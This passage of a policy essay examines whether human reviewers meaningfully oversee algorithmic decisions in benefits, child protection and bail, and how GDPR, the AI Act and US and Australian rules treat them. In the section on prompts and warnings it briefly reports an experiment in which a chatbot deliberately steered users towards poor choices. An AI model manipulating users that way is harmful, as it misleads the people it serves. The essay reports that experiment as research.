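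The labour ministry wanted about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and it adjusted the formula to come close to those shares. In 2015 it quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated in its own documents that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people.

That estimate allows a rough test of the 4% figure. Suppose each person had one correct profile. If the two versions of the formula disagreed about 10% of people, at least one version was wrong about each of them, so one version must have been wrong about at least 5% of people. Staff who changed fewer than 4% of profiles can't have corrected all of those mistakes, even if every change they made was right. The real error rate was probably much higher, because neither version was designed to estimate what help a person needed.

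The override rate understates how often staff overruled the program, because some of them changed the answers they typed in to get the profile they wanted. Niklas describes clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted it to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

Staff may also have seen little point in correcting a profile. In 2011, before the program existed, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any of this help, so someone with a better profile might still have received none. *Human in the loop*, a seminar notice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, describes the Polish research as evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm. That seems fair for the clerks who let the computer decide, but we can't tell from the override rate how many did.

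### When the software showed the wrong score

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a set of cases in which they knew the system had gone wrong, which the Polish data lacked. Since August 2016, Allegheny County has given staff at its child-protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The staff decide whether the county should investigate the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the system flagged the report, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

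For some time the software wrongly read parts of families' records as zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but about one in ten was off by more than five points. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with those they should have seen.

Staff considered more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

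Staff also overruled 34% of the flags, despite needing approval. Where the software had raised the flag by mistake, they overruled 43%.

The same researchers reanalysed the case in 2022, in a paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and were more cautious. The fault had not affected families at random. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, so staff may have reacted to an alarming phone call without suspecting the software. This makes no difference to the child, but it means the study shows that staff used other information, not that they could tell when the software was broken.

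The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, but there were only 41 such reports, and the result fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. This is compatible with the finding that staff overruled mistaken flags more often than flags in general, because a worker may notice that a flagged report looks weak and still be more likely to investigate it than she would have been without the flag.

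Several conditions helped these workers. They heard the allegation itself, they could look up the correct records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The software also gave no reasons for its score. The researchers suggest that showing how the score was made up might have exposed the fault, but might also have led staff not to open the records.

Human discretion also reduced a racial gap. If the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. Staff actually investigated 62% and 53%. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and a score can also correct people's bias. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment on child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm halved disparities in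 harm to children. Workers without it investigated Black children far more often than other children at the same underlying risk.

### Caseworkers who kept their own answer

The Pennsylvania data show what staff decided but not what they thought of the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. Teams with access discussed the report and reached a view before they looked up the score and took it into account.

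The caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with their judgment and never questioned them. They ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless because the team had to choose between investigating and doing nothing. When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the case. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score had changed. In both, the team had planned not to open a new investigation, and the score was high (16 and 20).

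Some of the objections were sound, although the pattern looks like selective adherence. The software used information about a family's past but not the new allegation, so a caseworker could reasonably discount a low score if a parent had just started drinking after a divorce. Other objections rested on a misunderstanding of the model, as caseworkers sometimes attributed a high score to a parent's criminal record, which the model didn't use.

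Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between the scores and the decisions. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and a ten-point rise in the score could still raise the odds of an investigation by as much as 80%. The study didn't follow the families afterwards, so it can't show whether the caseworkers were right to keep their own answers.

A randomised trial in another Pennsylvania county suggests that ignoring such scores can leave children worse off. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or go into foster care, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. This is good evidence that the scores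 affected decisions, and encouraging evidence that they helped. But reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care were away from the homes that prompted the first reports, and removal can do harm that a count of later reports doesn't measure.

### Judges against the algorithm

The strongest evidence that overruling can do harm comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and judges could overrule it for any reason. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

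Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge releases more people and so accepts more risk. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or get arrested. The algorithm could also release 80, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of its 80 would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices led to three more cases of misconduct for the same number of releases. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different risk cutoff performs equally well on this measure.

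The difficulty is that the algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers got around this in two steps:

1. Defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less by chance, so the judges saw similar defendants. For everyone below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gave an estimate of misconduct for the whole group.
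2. They repeated this for a range of risk scores. Together, the estimates show how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm released 70% of defendants, 80%, and so on, which they could compare with each judge's record.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

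A rough calculation from the study's averages shows how a judge could do worse than chance. If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those, or about 13 people, committed misconduct. The 17 people jailed would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases if released, a rate of about 9%. On these figures, the judges jailed people who posed less risk than those they released. The 9% is a shaky estimate, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it to about 3% or 15%.

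### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, although they overruled it about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, and their results didn't improve. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental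 health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford.

Letting only the better judges overrule the algorithm would require identifying them, and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that. The share of better judges could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The researchers suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the useful kinds of additional information, which doesn't require identifying the better judges first.

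These judges had little chance to learn what the algorithm had missed. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. The Allegheny hotline staff, by contrast, knew about an allegation that the score didn't take into account. The judges' legal task was also unusually narrow, because they had to weigh the same risks the algorithm predicted. A caseworker deciding whether to investigate a family has more to consider, so a decision that departs from the score isn't necessarily a mistake.

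Still, studies outside bail have found similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse recruits. A review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. But Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

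### Where officials overrule freely

The table compares field settings for which there is an override rate, including the American immigration officers discussed earlier.

| Setting | What overruling required | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | A justification | Under 4% of profiles |
| US immigration detention, 2022 and 2023 | A justification | About 3% of recommendations to detain |
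| Allegheny child-protection hotline | A supervisor's approval | 34% of flags to investigate |
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city | Nothing specific | 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain |

The effort of overruling can't alone explain this pattern. Hotline staff needed someone else's permission to overrule a flag, yet they overruled a third of them. They also had a practical reason, since the county could investigate only a limited number of families. Effort may still play some part, since the typical Kentucky judge usually rejected the recommendation when doing so took only a couple of words.

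Whether officials had their own basis for a decision seems to matter more. Hotline staff had the phone call and the family's records, and the Colorado teams had formed a view before they saw a score. A Polish clerk had much less to compare with the program's answer. The three profiles came in with the software, so nobody had ever assigned them without it. The clerk also received a finished category, whereas a caseworker who sees a score of 12 still has to decide what to do.

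Superiors also affect whether officials overrule the system. Judges are independent of the people who buy the software, and the county told the Colorado caseworkers that a score didn't oblige them to do anything. But American immigration officers' supervisors increasingly reversed releases that went against the tool. Even in Colorado, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

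*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of individual attention and neglected the setting. It groups the influences on frontline oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The comparison here supports that view, but it can't show which influence is strongest because the offices differ in so many ways. It also doesn't show that freedom to overrule is good, since the bail judges had plenty of freedom and most of them used it badly.

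An office may also become less willing to overrule its tool over time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced child-abuse hotline staff followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. The newer staff may have learned the job from the score, or the senior staff may have kept their old habits. If newcomers learn from the score, an office will lose independent judgement as its senior staff leave. The studies of Allegheny and Douglas counties would probably have missed this, because the Allegheny data end 17 months after the county introduced its tool and the Douglas recordings began soon after caseworkers there got theirs.

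## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

The law often requires that a human reviewer have real influence over a decision, but rarely specifies how to prove that influence. European and British data protection law applies stricter rules when no person was genuinely involved, so an agency can gain by naming a reviewer who does very little. American and Australian rules for government agencies depend on how much the AI influences the decision, so an agency gains less from a nominal reviewer, but agencies mostly assess themselves.

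### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing support would. An agency can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Governments will usually rely on the last exception because they can ask parliament for the law they need.

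An agency that uses one of these exceptions must tell the claimant that it automates the decision and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. She can also demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result.

The benefits official described earlier can accept a recommended refusal with one click. Her office needs a special law and must meet the extra duties only if that click doesn't count as human involvement, even though the software and her work are exactly the same either way.

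*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws and official documents from around the world and found that 20 restricted or regulated "solely" automated decisions. Most of these rules, read literally, stop applying as soon as a person has any part in the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

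### When a score is already the decision

The EU Court of Justice closed part of the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

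The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. Software had produced the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

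A 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The rate at which people follow a system can therefore change its legal status. The relevant rate is how often officials override unfavourable recommendations, not how often they override recommendations overall. Suppose software recommends approving 900 claims and refusing 100, and officials overrule 40 recommendations, all of them refusals. The overall override rate is only 4%, but officials have overruled 40% of the unfavourable recommendations, so an unfavourable recommendation is far from decisive.

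The Court's test also doesn't distinguish between officials who check every recommendation and find it correct and officials who never check. That seems reasonable for the Court's purpose, since a claimant needs to understand a decisive score whether or not anyone checked it, but it means the test doesn't measure the quality of review.

It is unclear how far the ruling applies when one department both runs the software and makes the decision. The Court was worried about a gap in protection where three separate parties were involved, whereas a department that does both can't say that another organisation holds the explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly, so that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's output, even when the official had real power to decide otherwise. If courts agree, the benefits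 official's full authority to allow the claim would not be enough to keep her office outside Article 22.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which arrangements qualify.

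The Act made the test explicit but reduced the consequences of failing it. British agencies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. An office that decides disability claims therefore has more reason than one that issues parking fines to make sure its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

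In guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office says that rubber-stamping by a person doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Reviewers need the authority and competence to overrule the system, and should weigh its output alongside everything else they know. By this standard, the one-sided duty to explain that Privacy International describes in its complaint about the Home Office wouldn't by itself make a decision automated, but it would be a reason to look closely at what officials do.

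According to Green, the British regulator and the European authorities have both warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. A high agreement rate is a sensible reason to investigate, but a lower rate would be a bad target, because pressure to disagree with accurate software would lead officials to change correct decisions.

### The AI Act and automation bias

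Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in public services, asylum and criminal justice. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

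Article 26 separately requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch, because the supplier controls the screen and the instructions, while the agency controls the workload, the training and the pressure from managers. A supplier can warn an official about automation bias but can't stop her office from giving her 300 files a day. They argue that courts should read the agency's duties as also covering awareness of the bias, which is plausible but untested.

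They also worry that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice probably wouldn't achieve much, since the on-screen reminder in the flight simulator failed.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as public benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for nearly three years before the oversight rules apply. The regulation also weakened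 a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so that organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 may never apply to some systems. A supplier can decide that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make people rely on a tool meant only to support them. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which rules out most benefit risk scores, but it might cover a tool that summarises a claimant's file.

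### Rules that look at the AI's influence

The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having someone sign the decision doesn't change its basis, so a nominal reviewer shouldn't take a system out of this category. An agency could still argue that its officials treat the output as a minor factor, which would be hard for an outsider to disprove.

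For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements in writing.

The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) similarly covers any AI that will "materially influence" administrative decisions affecting people, so a system can fall within the policy even if an official makes every final decision. The current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most federal departments and agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence.

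Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency must assess the effects of such a system and deal with the agreed risks before deploying it. If the agency rates the system high-risk, a board or senior executive must oversee it and review it at least once a year. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. They record the results in an internal register, so a claimant can't look up how her department rated the tool that influenced her claim.

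Under the guidance in the Australian Government's *Human-centred values*, agencies should consider whether decision-makers can override the AI, what they need to know about its limits, and what records they will keep of their reasoning. These are good questions, but an agency could answer all of them well without finding out whether its officials notice mistakes. The policy also aims to speed up AI adoption, so the same agencies have to promote these tools and judge their risks.

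### Australian legislation after Robodebt

The policy is an administrative rule, and Australia still lacks the general law on automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission asked the government to consider in 2023. The commission also wanted a body with the power to "monitor and audit" such decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and was still considering a framework in August 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

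Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and would require them to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep people accountable. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

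Reports differ on how firm that plan is. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* says the government is moving to regulate, while The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says it hasn't committed to introducing safeguards. A spokesperson for the attorney-general said in September that consultations were continuing, which suggests that the government intends to act but hasn't decided how. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the aged care tool whose results assessors reportedly couldn't override.

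### Who has to prove that the review was real

| Rule | Who has to show it | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The agency, which must be able to demonstrate that it uses data lawfully | How often decisions follow the score, and what reviewers can change |
| UK data protection law | The agency, under the same principle | Reviewers' authority, competence and use of other information |
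| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The supplier for the design and instructions, and the agency for its choice and support of overseers | Technical documents, records of decisions and expert testimony |
| US memo M-25-21 | The agency, mainly to its own AI officer and the budget office | Tests, impact assessments and monitoring |
| Australian policy | The agency, to its own senior officials, who report high-risk uses to the government's digital agency | Impact assessments, records of reasoning and yearly reviews |

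The burden falls mostly on the agency, which is sensible because it has the records. But outsiders usually examine those records only after someone complains, and a claimant sees only the letter about her own case. None of these rules clearly requires an agency to measure how many of the system's mistakes its reviewers catch.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act's duty would be particularly hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, which a regulator can't observe directly. They argue that a supplier should have to do more than provide a warning, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. If officials rely on the system too much, that could be evidence that the supplier or the agency failed in its duty.

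But one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful official can also make a mistake. Researchers usually demonstrate the bias with experiments that cover many decisions, and recreating an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the instructions officials received and the time they spent on each case.

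Such records are better at exposing bad review than at proving good review. An official who approved a forty-page file in 20 seconds can't have read it, but one who had it open for half an hour may not have read it either.

Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's own fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer might still have good reason to think the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has no fixed ratio that would settle the question. Unless people can agree that the selection was wrong, nobody can show that the reviewer was wrong to accept it. This is less of a problem for income-based benefits, where there is usually a correct amount.

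Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. They think testing reviewers would provide better evidence, but doubt lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system.

They also note that Article 14 doesn't mention algorithm aversion. A supplier could respond by encouraging reviewers to reject too much advice. Lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in control, but the claimant or defendant usually bears the consequences.

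### Green's case against oversight rules

Enforcing these rules better would not satisfy Green, who thinks that most of them rest on a mistake. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if people can recognise and correct the algorithms' mistakes.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably.
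4. The rules therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected.
5. When a tool does harm, the blame falls on the official who operated it, and the leaders and suppliers who chose and designed it escape.

Of the 41 policy documents Green reviewed, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. But Green argues that officials with discretion often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the algorithm doesn't reliably help, because explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

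A Wisconsin case illustrates the fourth step. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because there is no point in showing judges a score that can't change any sentences, and if it can change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

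Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two officers. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without describing what the person does. The paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. It cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI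 was better than the person and to improve it when the person was better. This is a problem for oversight rules, since agencies often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff.

### How well the argument holds up

The third step of Green's argument is too sweeping. The results of most bail judges support it, but a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm, and Green acknowledges the Allegheny hotline staff as an exception. If people do better when they have useful information that the software lacks, a rule that guaranteed them such information might work.

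The fourth step has less evidence. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend their algorithms, but doesn't show how many they would have rejected without it. Some governments might have used the same software with no reviewer. If so, oversight rules could do some good even if reviewers catch only a few mistakes.

The point about blame is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good reviewers are. Even perfect review wouldn't settle whether the police should use facial recognition at all. If a department can always blame the official who clicked "accept", its leaders have less reason to ask that question.

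### Justifying the tool first

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it for important decisions. An agency would first have to show that the use doesn't break a fixed rule, such as a ban on police facial recognition. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make simple, rule-based decisions mostly by itself. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. Between these two cases, people should still decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

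Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test the combination, first on members of the public and then on the officials who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

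This is almost the reverse of an adoption default, under which a manager has to justify not using AI. The American and Australian rules partly follow this approach by requiring assessments in advance, but neither requires public approval.

Robodebt shows both the appeal and the weakness of the proposal. A duty to publish the results of the 2015 pilot might have stopped the scheme, but a manager withheld a briefing on the pilot even from the department's head. Agencies that write their own justifications can leave out bad news, so someone independent would need access to the test data. The proposal would also delay good tools, which harms people who are already waiting too long for a decision.

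### In defence of individual review

Some defenders of human review appeal to justice rather than accuracy. Green cites Reuben Binns (2020), who argues that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, a woman asking for emergency housing is entitled to have someone consider her circumstances, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. Aziz Huq (2020), whom Green also cites, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. Binns's argument seems strongest where the law leaves room for judgement, and much weaker for a pension calculation. It also doesn't justify rubber-stamping, because an official can't consider the woman's circumstances without reading her file.

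Another defence is that somebody should have to answer for each decision. A named official can explain a refusal, and a court can question her. Green worries that such officials will become scapegoats, which is a good reason to hold them responsible only for what they had the power and time to check, and to hold senior staff responsible for the rest. Australia's policy takes a step towards this by requiring agencies to name an accountable person for each use of AI that the policy covers.

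I find the defence based on contestability the most convincing. Green expects little from human intervention after the decision, partly because people tend to override algorithms badly. But much of the evidence for this concerns people who receive an algorithm's advice and no new facts from the person affected. Someone who contests a refusal can supply a payslip or a doctor's letter that the software never had.

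Contested cases are also more likely to contain mistakes. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrongly. Ten of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, and so do 30 of those refused correctly. A quarter of the reviewer's 40 files then contain an error, compared with 2% of all the refusals. Under the earlier model, a check is now worthwhile if it takes up to ten and a half minutes, rather than 50 seconds.

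The other ten wrongly refused claimants get nothing, and Green is right that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. The GDPR guarantees people information about a system's logic when a decision is automated. If an agency can use a nominal reviewer to keep a decision from counting as automated, the claimant may lose the explanation she needs to contest it.

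## Can review be kept real when AI is the default?

Agencies can make human review more real, but doing so usually takes up much of the time the software saves. In one experiment, making people pause before they saw an AI's answer more than tripled their success rate on questions where the AI was wrong. People with no AI still did nearly twice as well on those questions.

Few of the proposed remedies have much evidence from government offices. In the examples from government, child-protection teams in Douglas County reached their own view before looking at a risk score, two American counties withheld scores from some staff at random, and Home Office experts audited asylum summaries. Most of the evidence discussed here on prompts, explanations and duties to give reasons comes from students and people recruited online, while most of the evidence on seeded errors and independent second opinions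 comes from medicine. Officials are harder to recruit. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested 150 laypeople in an experiment inspired by a system used in Spain, although prison and court officials would have made it more realistic.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

An official who records her own answer before she sees the software's can't use the software's answer as her starting point. The record also shows how often the advice changed her mind. If she sees "refuse" first and then refuses, nobody can tell whether she would have refused anyway. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed people each recommendation only after they had made an initial choice.

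Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people decide before they see an AI's suggestion, alongside two simpler delays. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

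| | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Suggestion after deciding, waiting or clicking | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The three delays did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people record their own answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. Delays also barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that they did some harm on questions the AI got right. The figures imply that accuracy on those questions was about 72% when participants saw the suggestion immediately and 67% after a delay.

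Something similar may happen in offices. In Douglas County, where the teams decided before seeing the scores, the scores seem to have changed very few decisions. That protects families when a score is wrong, but it also means accurate scores do little to improve decisions. An official who knows that her department tracks every change of mind may also stick to her first answer to avoid looking indecisive.

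The main drawback is the time it takes, because an official has to read the file to form a real view. A department might try to save time by asking officials for a first answer only when the software is about to recommend refusal, but they would soon learn that the request signals a refusal. The department would have to choose which claims need a first answer by type or at random. Even then, a hurried official could enter a guess and wait for the software to correct it.

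### Prompts and warnings

Researchers call such delays *cognitive forcing*, a deliberate interruption that makes someone think before acting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. In a benefits office, the software could prompt the official to explain why a recommended refusal might be wrong.

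Later tests are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned tasks with a chatbot that tried to steer them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. People without any help went along with 71.7% of these attempts. A well-timed warning cut that to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The paper also cites Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who found that forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

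These people faced manipulation in a conversation, which differs from an official reading a wrong recommendation. The warnings also came from a second AI that looked for manipulation. If a department had software that could recognise wrong recommendations, it would do better to block them than to warn officials about them.

Prompts can also make review worse. *Who Does What?*, a classification of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which cognitive forcing increased automation bias, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. Staff may dislike even the prompts that work, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the participants who most liked and trusted the system did worse when it was wrong.

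### Explanations

Explanations are popular because they add little work for the official, but they often fail to reduce over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared AI advice alone with advice accompanied by the features behind it, similar examples, or both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations improved how people relied on the AI. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

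An explanation is more likely to help if it lets an official check for mistakes quickly. "Income was the most important factor" gives her nothing to verify. If the income figure links to the payslip, she can see in seconds whether the payslip belongs to somebody else. But the software can't link to a doctor's letter it overlooked, so links are better for catching wrong facts than missing ones.

### Giving reasons for accepting

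A department could require officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. In the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile, requiring a 20-minute explanation only for overrides made checking less worthwhile. If accepting a recommendation required the same explanation, overriding it would take no extra time, and this effect would disappear.

Writing reasons for 300 decisions would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and five hours of a seven-hour day even at one minute each. It would take less time to require reasons only for decisions that harm the claimant. An official would then have to justify a refusal even when she agreed with the software.

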